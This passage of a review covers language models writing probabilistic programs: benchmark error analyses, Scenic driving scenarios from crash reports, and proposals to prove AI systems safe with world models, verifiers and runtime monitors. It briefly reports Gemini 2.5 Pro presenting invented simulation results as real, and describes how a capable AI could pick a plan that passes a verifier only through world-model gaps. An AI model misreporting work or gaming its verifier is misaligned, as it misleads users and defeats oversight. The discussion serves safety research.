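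Two of the researchers checked 200 of QUITE's numerical statements and found that 96.5% described the probabilities correctly. At that rate, a network with 27 statements would contain about one faulty statement. Most of the faults were tiny probabilities rounded to zero. But an answer counts as correct only if it is within one part in 10,000 of the true value, so even these small errors may have caused a few correct translations to be marked wrong.

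A second version of the dataset replaces the numbers with words such as "unlikely" (20%), "highly unlikely" (5%) and "almost no chance" (2%). These percentages come from a survey of more than 100 people. On this version, the trained translator got only 1.3% of the answers right, and GPT-4 with guided reasoning got 8.7%.

These scores measure translation poorly, because the words no longer contain the information needed for an exact answer. In the gallstone problem, both 1.87% and 1.01% would usually become "almost no chance". A perfect translator using the survey's scale would turn both into 2% and give an answer of about 2% instead of 1.13%. It would also have to rescale some numbers, because the three amylase ranges for patients with gallstones would become 95%, 5% and 2%, which add up to 102%.

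The size of the errors is a better measure here. The root-mean-square error, counting missing answers as 50%, was 0.319 for the trained translator and 0.341 for GPT-4. Always answering 50% would give 0.363, so neither system extracted much information from the problem text.

### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

A program that doesn't run at least alerts the user, who can ask for another one. A program that runs but misstates the text is more dangerous because it returns an ordinary-looking probability, such as 1.75% for the gallstone patient. Call this a silent error. Subtracting the correct answers from the programs that ran gives a rough count of silent errors in the two studies:

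| Translator and target | Did not run or gave no answer | Ran, wrong answer | Silent share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Python arithmetic, BLInD | 5% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, Python simulation, BLInD | 5% | 48% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5, ProbLog, BLInD | 15% | 22% | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B, ProbLog, BLInD | 11% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Trained Mistral-7B, ProbLog, QUITE | 29% | 17% | 37% |
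| GPT-4 Turbo, ProbLog, QUITE | 76% | 5% | 6% |

The share of mistakes that are silent depends heavily on the language. Nearly all of Llama 3's Python programs ran, so nearly all of its mistakes in Python were silent. It was less proficient in ProbLog, and its mistakes there showed up as syntax errors. A low share of silent mistakes can therefore mean only that the translator is bad at syntax, as with GPT-4 on QUITE.

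As models learn the syntax, the remaining errors are therefore more likely to be silent. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) shows this in answer set programming, a logic language without probabilities. Letting the language model revise its programs reduced syntax errors from 360 to 18. Most of the remaining errors were errors of meaning, and the number of programs that returned a wrong answer rose slightly.

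Error messages don't reveal these mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the forms they take in logic, such as a reversed "if", a missing "not", swapped arguments, an omitted statement or an invented one. In legal texts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found programs with invented assumptions about harm or about which obligations survive a contract. In probabilistic programs, changing one name can introduce a mistake. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) gives the example of the Poisson and negative binomial distributions, which make different assumptions about how widely counts vary. Diagnostics can reveal some of these mistakes when there are data, but a word problem has no data to compare with the program.

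The counts above also miss some silent errors, because both studies checked only the answer, not each line of the program. If the gallstone program lacked its condition statement, its answer of 1.14% would pass BLInD's test but fail QUITE's, which has a stricter tolerance. Far more errors go undetected with yes-or-no questions. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), a comparison of formal languages for logic problems, counts a problem as solved if the program is well formed and the solver's output is correct, and on one of its datasets a random guess has a 50% chance of being correct. Testing the same program with several questions would expose more mistakes, since a faulty rule is unlikely to give the right answer every time.

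### When the program is right but inference fails

A correct translation can still give a poor answer if inference is too slow or inexact. This was rarely a problem in BLInD, where inference took milliseconds and the language model took seconds to write the program. But BLInD's networks are unusually easy because no event depends directly on more than one other event.

The simulations could be inexact when the condition was improbable. If a question fixes the outcomes of nine independent 50–50 events, only about 2,000 of a million runs would meet the condition, and the standard error could reach 1.1 percentage points. Even a perfect program's estimate would then often fall outside BLInD's tolerance of one point. Most questions probably fix fewer events, so this may explain only a few of the errors in the table.

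Larger problems require a choice between speed and precision. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) describes both exact and Monte Carlo inference. In its experiments on Biomine, a large biological database, the exact method searched for connections of at most two or three steps.

A lenient test can also make an approximate method look more accurate than it is. The inference engine in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) passed all 44 of its tests using belief propagation, which is fast but generally approximate when the dependencies form loops. But it only had to put each probability on the correct side of 0.5, so an answer of 0.51 would have passed wherever 0.99 did.

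### Current reasoning models, with and without a program

The language models tested in BLInD and QUITE date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common. Nobody appears to have published results on either benchmark for recent reasoning models both with and without programs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It tests whether language models update probabilities correctly as evidence arrives.

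In their ProteinWorld test, a model has to identify a protein from the results of up to six experiments. There are eight possible classes of protein, all with invented names, and each class has typical values for eight hidden attributes. If θ is the class, a the attributes and y the result of experiment ξ, the probability of the result is

p(y | θ, ξ) = ∫ p(y | a, ξ) · p(a | θ) da.

The integral averages over every combination of attributes the class could have. It has an exact formula in the simple version of the test, but the hard version requires numerical approximation, such as simulation.

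Without reasoning, all five open models tested gave poor probabilities, even in the simple version. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, which made their answers almost exactly right regardless of how many experiments they had seen. In that mode, they set up the problem correctly and made only a few arithmetic errors, but they used thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already correct. So for problems with an exact formula, reasoning models no longer need a program to calculate the answer, although GPT-4 clearly did in 2023.

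In the hard version, reasoning alone was not enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results as if it had. When allowed to run Python, it wrote a working simulation and identified the protein about as well as the researchers' Bayesian reference method, which also relied on simulation here. Running a program thus made a large difference in this test, and it gave readers a calculation they could rerun.

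Filbry and colleagues tested code on only one model, from 2025. Their prompts also stated every distribution and its parameters exactly, so there was little to translate. The results show that current models can do the inference, but they don't show how often the models would misread 27 statements about car insurance.

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were asked to think step by step before predicting a whole number. They were right between 6% and 9% of the time, while guessing would have given 6.25%. The test used small samples and a single prompt, and asking a model to think in steps differs from using its built-in reasoning mode. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that good results on one Bayesian task carry over to another.

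*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) shows that using programs can lower a weak model's accuracy. On a collection of logic tasks, the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.7% in plain text and 43.9% with Python, although 83.5% of its Python programs ran. Python did help on some tasks, such as tracking five objects as they changed places, where accuracy rose from 78.8% to 100%. A program is useful if the translation is easier than the reasoning it replaces, which depends on both the task and the model.

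A program can also keep answers consistent from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked models sets of related questions about future events and checked whether the probabilities in each set contradicted each other. Someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. When the related questions came in separate conversations, most sets contained a contradiction. When they came in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

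Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of a system's beliefs to make them consistent and let people inspect them. A saved probabilistic program could serve as that record. It would help only if every conversation used the same program, since separate translations can disagree.

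## Crash reports turned into driving tests

Accident reports leave out most of the numbers that a simulation needs. A report may describe a cyclist running into a stationary car but omit the cyclist's speed and the weather. A probabilistic program can represent each missing detail with a distribution, so a single report yields many versions of the crash. Engineers can then test an automated vehicle's software on all of them in a simulator.

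This lets them test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on real roads. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) cites an estimate that a driving system would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show statistically that it is about as safe as a human driver.

### Scenic, a language for traffic situations

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a probabilistic programming language built for this kind of testing. A scene is an arrangement of cars and other objects at one moment. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes and over what the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in them do next.

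The program below simplifies an example from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), in which a badly parked car pulls out in front of the vehicle under test. The numbers are made up.

```
lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)        # any lane on the map

behavior PullOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > 15:
        wait                          # stay parked for now
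    do FollowLaneBehavior(laneToFollow=lane)

ego = Car on lane.centerline,         # the vehicle under test
    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=Range(8, 12))

Car offset by (Range(2, 4), Range(20, 40)),
    facing Range(-20, 20) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut()

require (distance from ego to intersection) > 50
```

The first line picks a lane at random, so the program covers many road layouts. The vehicle under test, which Scenic calls "ego", drives along that lane at 8 to 12 metres per second (29 to 43 km/h). In a real test, the software under test would drive it. The second car stands 2 to 4 metres to the right and 20 to 40 metres ahead, angled up to 20 degrees from the road. It pulls out when the ego comes within 15 metres. The last line is a condition statement that excludes scenes where the ego starts within 50 metres of an intersection.

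The program has no query line. Each run returns one concrete situation, which a simulator such as CARLA or MetaDrive plays out. A separate tool then checks whether the vehicle followed a safety rule, such as never hitting anything. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, uses the same kind of ranges to cover many variants of a situation with one program.

Small edits can change the results a lot. Suppose the ego takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At speed v, it needs 0.5v + v²/16 metres to stop. If the parked car blocks the lane at once, and we ignore the length of both cars, the ego can barely stop within 15 metres at its highest speed of 12 m/s. If an engineer changes the 15 to 12, the ego collides at any speed above 10.4 m/s, which happens in about 39% of the runs.

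### From a collision report to a program

In *ScenicNL*, Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such programs from accident reports. They collected over 500 reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles had published over five years on collisions involving automated vehicles. Fewer than 30 example Scenic programs were publicly available, far too few to train a language model on.

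The main idea is to settle what happened in ordinary English before writing any code. The language model first simulates three crash experts, who each list the relevant objects and then agree on a final list. In one report, a cyclist hits a paused car operated by the company Cruise. One expert lists the car's rear fender as a separate object and another the intersection, but the final list contains only the car and the cyclist. The model then identifies details missing from the report, and the three experts propose an answer or a distribution for each, using wider distributions when they are less certain.

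Next, the model writes the constants, behaviours and positions as separate parts of the program. Constrained decoding restricts some of its output to permitted options, such as objects that exist in CARLA, and the prompt includes example programs similar to the one it has to write. The Scenic compiler checks each part, and if there is an error, the model receives the message and tries again. One such error was missing quotation marks around a truck's name. Finally, the system joins the parts and runs the whole program, again with a limited number of retries.

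For the cyclist, the system produced constants such as

```
BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)
BIKE_BRAKING_THRESHOLD = TruncatedNormal(5, 1, 4, 6)
```

The first line gives the cyclist's speed a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The second sets the braking threshold between 4 and 6, most likely near 5. These numbers are guesses, because the system had listed the cyclist's behaviour before the accident among the missing details.

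### Programs that compile and programs that match

Elmaaroufi and colleagues measured how many programs compiled and asked people who knew Scenic to rate how accurately the programs represented the reports. The table compares the full system with simpler ways of prompting a language model.

| Method | Programs that compiled | Accuracy, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of Scenic | 1% | 2.3 |
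| Description and fixed example programs | 11% | 3.1 |
| Description and examples similar to the report | 1% | 3.9 |
| Constrained decoding | 26% | 3.2 |
| ScenicNL | 90% | 4.1 |

The full system was far better at producing valid code, partly because the simpler methods got no feedback from the compiler. Its accuracy rating was only slightly higher than the 3.9 for the method that put similar examples in the prompt.

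Elmaaroufi and colleagues do not say what share of the programs both ran and matched the crash report. The 90% is the share that compiled, and the compiler does not check types or references, so some could still fail when run. The 4.1 is an average on a scale where 4 means only minor details are missing and 5 means the program captures everything essential. This average covers only some of the "easy" reports, which involve one moving road user. CARLA had no suitable map for most of the "medium" reports, and the "hard" ones involved manoeuvres, such as overtaking, that Scenic did not provide ready-made.

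The model is prompted to pick the closest town and the closest behaviours from a list, even if none fits. An engineer reading the finished program can see which ones it picked, but not whether they were a poor match for the crash report.

### Later systems with forms and templates

Several later systems constrain the language model more. Safa and colleagues have GPT-4o mini use the text of the report and a sketch of the crash to fill in a form with fields for the weather, road, vehicles and traffic violations. The model then checks its answers against both sources, and a fixed template turns the form into a Scenic program.

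Judged against forms that people had filled in for the same 50 crashes, the model's forms were 100% correct for the weather and the road, 98% for the broken rules and 97% for the vehicles. Filling in the form is easier than writing a program, because most fields offer only a few options. For example, the only vehicle types are "car" and "truck", so the form has no entry for the cyclist who hit the Cruise car.

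If a report gives no speed, the software assumes 10 m/s, which the template then turns into a range from 8 to 12 m/s. If the report gives no direction, the software assumes the vehicles were driving towards each other, since that is the most dangerous arrangement. Defaults look the same as reported facts in the finished program, so an engineer has to check the form to tell them apart.

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) also uses templates. Its language model sets values for MetaDrive, such as vehicle speeds and the gap between vehicles, and selects movements such as sudden braking. *SAFE Harnessing LLM for Scenario Driven ADS Testing from Multimodal Crash Data* (2026) uses both text and images from crash reports. It adds retrieved information and a self-check because language models often invent details and get the road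 layout wrong.

*Language Conditioned Traffic Generation* presents an earlier system that turns a description directly into starting positions and movements for each vehicle, without writing a program. An engineer can watch the result, but has no line such as "brake at 5 metres" to question or change.

Researchers have also continued to study free-form programs. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic programs, using 146 descriptions paired with reference programs. Comparing a generated program with a reference is a closer check than testing whether it compiles.

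### What an engineer can do with the program

Because the scenario is readable, an engineer can change one line and rerun the program to test whether a crash would also have happened in the rain or with a slower cyclist. ScenicNL writes a program in about two minutes. By contrast, Elmaaroufi and colleagues report that a project at Waymo, which develops automated vehicles, paid trained experts to reconstruct 72 crashes before it could run such tests.

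Variation also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Fremont and colleagues started from one image in which a neural network had failed to detect cars correctly. They wrote a Scenic program for that scene and varied some features while keeping others fixed, which revealed a general gap in the network's training data. After they replaced part of the data to fill the gap, the network also did better on its original test images.

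An engineer can also compare the program with the report sentence by sentence. If the report says that a car "pulled out as we approached", the loop in the PullOut behaviour should represent that. The Scenic code doesn't record which sentence each part represents, but ScenicNL's written discussion between the experts helps because it lists the details that the report left out.

The cyclist's speed shows why this comparison is useful. Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so 10 means 36 km/h, which is very fast for a cyclist in city traffic. Ten miles per hour would be ordinary, so the system may have mixed up the units. If the braking threshold is a distance in metres, a cyclist who brakes 5 metres from the car at 10 m/s must decelerate at 10 m/s², which is more than a bicycle can manage. At 10 miles per hour, 2 m/s² is enough. Correcting the speed could therefore prevent the collision,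 and the engineer would have to look for another cause, such as a distracted cyclist who brakes too late.

### The same collision with a different cause

A simulated crash can match the report in every visible detail and still misrepresent why it happened. One report used by Safa and colleagues describes a driver who apparently fell asleep, drifted across the centre line and hit an oncoming Volkswagen. Their simulation reproduces the road, the weather, the positions of the cars and the type of collision. But the form only has fields for how each vehicle moves and which rules somebody broke, so it can't record why the driver drifted.

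The cause of a crash matters because it affects what happens in the seconds before impact. Suppose a car has to move 3 metres sideways to enter the oncoming lane. A sleeping driver who drifts at half a metre per second takes 6 seconds, while a driver who pulls out to overtake might take 2 seconds. The vehicle under test would have three times as long to react to the sleeping driver, even though both crashes could end with the cars in the same positions.

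The form can preserve the cause of a crash when that cause translates directly into how a car moves. In another report, a car's brakes failed, so the simulated car entered the intersection without stopping.

That example also shows why a count of violations is hard to interpret. Safa and colleagues ran their scenarios with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and report that the intended violations occurred consistently across 2,000 variations of each scenario. When the scenario itself forces a car into the intersection, the violation confirms that the simulation follows the crash report but provides little evidence of how well Autoware drives.

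### From a passed test to a safe vehicle

Some crash reports make weak tests. A typical "easy" report in ScenicNL's collection describes an automated vehicle that was legally stopped when another driver hit it from behind. The vehicle's software could have done little to prevent the crash, so a pass or a failure would be weak evidence of how well it drives.

If the vehicle has a real chance to avoid the crash and passes all 2,000 independently sampled variations, one can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.15% of such variations. That bound, like any safety proof that uses the program as its world model, covers only the situations the program generates, in the proportions it assigns to them. In the parked-car example, changing the speed range from 8–12 to 6–10 m/s reduces collisions from 39% to none, even though the vehicle brakes no better. Crash reports also describe only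 accidents that have already happened, while a new driving system may fail in ways that nobody has reported.

The simulator is another source of error. To measure this error, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) repeated simulated tests with a real vehicle on a closed track. In the scenario, the vehicle turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian, played by a dummy on the track, starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

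Of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the vehicle hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Simulation was useful for choosing which cases to try with a real vehicle, but about one "safe" result in 15 was wrong. The conditions also favoured agreement, because the researchers tested a single scenario and had built a detailed digital copy of the track. ScenicNL, by contrast, has to use whichever of CARLA's existing maps is closest to the accident site.

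*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) proposes a way to check, without a test track, whether a failure found in simulation also occurs with real data. The method uses a Scenic program to search labelled recordings of real traffic for matching scenes. This works only if somebody has recorded a matching scene, and recordings of crashes with full sensor data are scarce.

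## A proposal to prove AI systems safe using written world models

Simulated crashes only show how a vehicle behaves in the situations tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes stronger evidence for AI systems that could do serious damage. This would be a mathematical proof that the system stays within agreed limits, or at least a calculated upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

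They argue that tests alone can't provide this, because testers can miss a failure. ChatGPT went through several months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

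### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three components to the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as a collision probability below one in a million per trip. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, with either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

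Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should express a level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of overestimating danger.

A verifier can prove some things without a world model, such as that a dose calculator never outputs more than 5 milligrams. Whether 5 milligrams is harmful depends on the patient, so a proof about harm also needs a model of the patient.

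The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier checks its outputs against the world model. People have to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI. This may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good strategy for playing it. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

### Six levels of world model

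Staton calls probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate" for such a world model, which should be interpretable and cover psychology as well as physics. He asks who would write the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
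| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it takes specific human-made models seriously |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

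Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other settings they know well or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models would be accurate enough for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. One alternative they suggest is having language models write probabilistic programs, citing work by Wong, Elmaaroufi and their colleagues.

They place this method at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs. An unaudited program from ScenicNL would therefore fall short of Level 3. An expert audit should catch mistakes like the cyclist's implausible speed. Level 4 is much harder to reach because it requires a proof that the program allows for everything physics allows. Nobody could derive a guess such as the 5% chance of a pulled muscle from physical laws.

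Dalrymple and colleagues also say that the method may produce world models that are "interpretable by default" if the language models learn from code written by human programmers, or if the system forces or encourages the programs to be interpretable by translating them to and from natural language.

Current language models satisfy the first alternative, since they learn from large amounts of human code. But the sports programs that left out an athlete's injury were also written in ordinary, readable code. Translating a program into English and back could reveal swapped arguments, because the English version would name the wrong winner, but not a missing cause, which would be absent from both versions. Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges for this method.

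### A bound on the probability of a flood

Suppose an AI controls the gate of a reservoir and plans two hours ahead. In each hour it either holds the water back or releases some. With made-up numbers, the world model could be

```
var high = flip(firstHour === 'hold' ? 0.10 : 0.02)
var flood = high && flip(secondHour === 'hold' ? 0.50 : 0.01)
```

The water starts at a normal level. It becomes high during the first hour with probability 0.10 if the AI holds it back and 0.02 if the AI releases some. High water causes a flood in the second hour with probability 0.50 if the AI holds it back and 0.01 if it releases some. The specification limits the probability of a flood to at most 0.002.

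| First hour | Second hour | Probability of a flood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | Reject |
| Hold | Release | 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 | Accept |
| Release | Hold | 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 | Reject |
| Release | Release | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 | Accept |

If the verifier allows only the two accepted plans, the probability of a flood is at most 0.001, no matter which one the AI chooses or why.

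A realistic program has too many possible histories to list like this. Running it many times is a poor substitute when harm is rare. In 1,000 runs of the plan that holds and then releases, there is a 37% chance of seeing no flood. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A method that covers every case only if it runs forever is at Level 6. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can calculate, after a finite time, how much it has left unchecked.

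*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for formal verification of probabilistic programs, including proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits and proofs that a system learned and inferred correctly from the specified data. The second kind of proof would rule out errors like the omitted constants that may have distorted Domke's weights.

Such proofs may be hard to find, but they are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of only 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, so nobody would have to trust the AI. The checker would still take the world model as given. If a translator had swapped two conditions, as in the gallstone example, the checker could approve a valid proof about the wrong program.

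### A jammed gate and the gap between model and world

Now suppose that the gate is jammed 5% of the time, and that a jammed gate holds the water back whatever the AI decides. The program has no variable for this. For the plan that holds and then releases, the true probability of a flood is

0.95 · 0.10 · 0.01 + 0.05 · 0.10 · 0.50 = 0.00345.

For the plan that releases in both hours, it is 0.0027. Both accepted plans now exceed the limit of 0.002. The proof is correct, but only for a reservoir whose gate never jams.

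Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects to the whole approach because of this gap between the model and the physical world. Someone has to establish, by inspection and measurement, that the real gate, sensors and river behave like their counterparts in the program. An inspector can miss a cause of harm just as a tester can miss a failure, and the proof does not reduce this uncertainty.

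A capable AI could make the problem worse. If it searches thousands of plans for one that achieves its goal and passes the verifier, it may well find one that passes only because the world model underestimates a danger. The error then affects the chosen plan more than it would a randomly picked one.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself. Some of this uncertainty is Knightian, meaning nobody can put a single probability on it. An engineer who knows that gates jam, but not how often, could enter a range from 0 to 5%. The verifier would have to use the worst value, get 0.00345 and reject the plan.

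The engineer might then add a second gate that can release the water on its own. If the two gates jam independently, both are jammed only 0.25% of the time. The bound falls to 0.0011, and the verifier accepts the plan. But independence is a further assumption, and it could be wrong because a hard frost could jam both gates.

For causes that nobody has thought of, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple allowance. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

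(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step is an hour and ε is 0.001, the guarantee is 90% for 100 hours but only 37% for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A 99% guarantee for 1,000 hours would require an ε of about 0.00001. ε cannot be derived from the proof. It has to be estimated from experience or judgment, which are weakest for the unprecedented situations that worry Dalrymple and colleagues most.

They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator who reads the reservoir program can ask what happens if the gate jams, and an engineer can add a line for that case and rerun the proof. But the regulator has to think of the question first, so explicit assumptions are a better reason to write the model down than to call the result a guarantee.

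### Monitoring the fit of the model

Another safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with what happens while the system is in use. If they diverge, a trustworthy backup system takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the backup essential because simply switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

In the reservoir, the value of monitoring depends on the plan. If the AI tries to release water in the first hour and the gate is jammed, a sensor can show that the gate has not moved while the operators still have time to start a pump. If the AI holds the water back first, the water may already be high by the time anyone discovers the jam.

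Monitoring is slower to detect a wrong number in the model. Suppose the model puts the probability of a flood after releasing high water at 0.01, but the true probability is 0.03. Over 100 such hours, the expected number of floods is three instead of one, so the operators would probably have to see several floods before they could be confident that the model was wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again at the end. Shorter periods make the proofs easier. But ten periods of 100 hours carry the same total risk from unknown causes as one period of 1,000 hours, unless somebody notices and corrects the model's errors between periods.

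### People, toxins and the meaning of harm

A world model for many AI systems would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for every one of them, without saying which is most likely.

This works well if the set can be small. If the set includes pedestrians who may step in front of a car at any moment, almost no plan except staying parked will pass, but if it leaves them out, the proof does not cover them. Somebody has to decide which pedestrian behaviour to include, and that decision is a prediction about what people will do.

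Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This may be true, but the AI's own model could be spread across the weights of a neural network, where nobody can audit it. The argument therefore doesn't show that people could have an accurate model they can read.

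Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and say that researchers would have to infer those facts from data, using cautious estimates. The proof would then rest on a statistical claim.

Writing the specification is also difficult, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover all the advice a chatbot might give. People could use a measurable proxy instead, but it may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it.

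Dalrymple and colleagues reply that work can begin with narrow properties, such as that nobody can log into a computer without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. Safety can also be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, one can specify that a car must not collide with anything, even if nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian. These goals are useful, but achieving them would not show that the method can handle a general-purpose assistant.

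### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

The argument applies to the formal description of a computer. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend proofs to the hardware, with sensors that detect tampering and erase cryptographic keys. They list a practical framework for such hardware among the unsolved problems. The extended proofs would also depend on a model of the hardware, so the jammed-gate problem would recur at a lower level.

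Dalrymple and colleagues more modestly recommend a portfolio in which testing and other less resource-intensive methods continue alongside work on proofs. This position is easier to defend because a bound can be useful without being the only protection.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, his successor Nora Ammann explains that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

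The plan had three strands, covering mathematical tools, the training of specialised AI to use them, and applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for the applications strand.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for the specialised AI, but cancelled that strand in late 2025 and put the money into the mathematical tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He now thinks that many of the necessary abilities will soon arrive without the programme's help.

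ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications that would have combined software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity its priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient to AI, for example by securing software that an AI might attack.

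The plan still includes written world models. The toolkit is meant to handle random events, physical processes and Knightian uncertainty, with specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

The cybersecurity work needs a much simpler world model than work on rivers or roads does. The model mostly has to describe which inputs a program can receive and what an attacker can do. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects' targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

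There is good evidence that proofs can protect real machines in this narrower sense. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One component was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Such proofs have historically taken much more work as systems grow, and ARIA hopes that AI will change that. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's account of its call for projects, leaves open how far AI can extend them. Teams in the project work in eight-week sprints so that they can keep adjusting their goals.

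Outside cybersecurity, the reported results are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA has not yet reported an AI system that manages a supply chain, or anything else in the physical world, with a proven bound on the probability of harm.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated the full process of getting from natural language to such a bound, in which a language model writes the world model, experts audit it, and a verifier proves that an AI is safe within it. The closest precedent is the Scenic experiment on a test track, which used a hand-written program and simulated tests instead of a proof.

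## What a readable program shows and what it hides

Dalrymple and colleagues want experts to audit the world models that language models write. An audit helps only if the experts can find the mistakes. How hard the mistakes are to find depends partly on who wrote the program, who chose its numbers and which checks it has already passed.

| System | Who writes the world model | Who sets the numbers | Check on the translation | What the researchers measured |
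|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding model | An algorithm, from the text | People set the priors | Readers can trace the derivation | Correct answers |
| Tug-of-war dialogue, Wong and colleagues | People, or Codex from an explanation | Mostly people; Codex for vague words | None built in | Examples only, no error count |
| Model Olympics | Llama, for each story | Llama | The program has to run | Agreement with people's judgments |
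| LaBToM | People | People, adjusted to fit ratings | A grammar restricts the output | Correct translations, agreement with people's ratings |
| Battleship | People, from the rules | People | None during the game | Correct answers, success in the game |
| *RefineStat* | A language model | A language model, then the data | Inference diagnostics and fit | Prediction of data |
| QUITE | A language model | The text | The program has to run | Correct, wrong and missing answers |
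| ScenicNL | A language model | The crash report, or else the language model | Compiler | Programs that compiled, ratings by people who knew Scenic |
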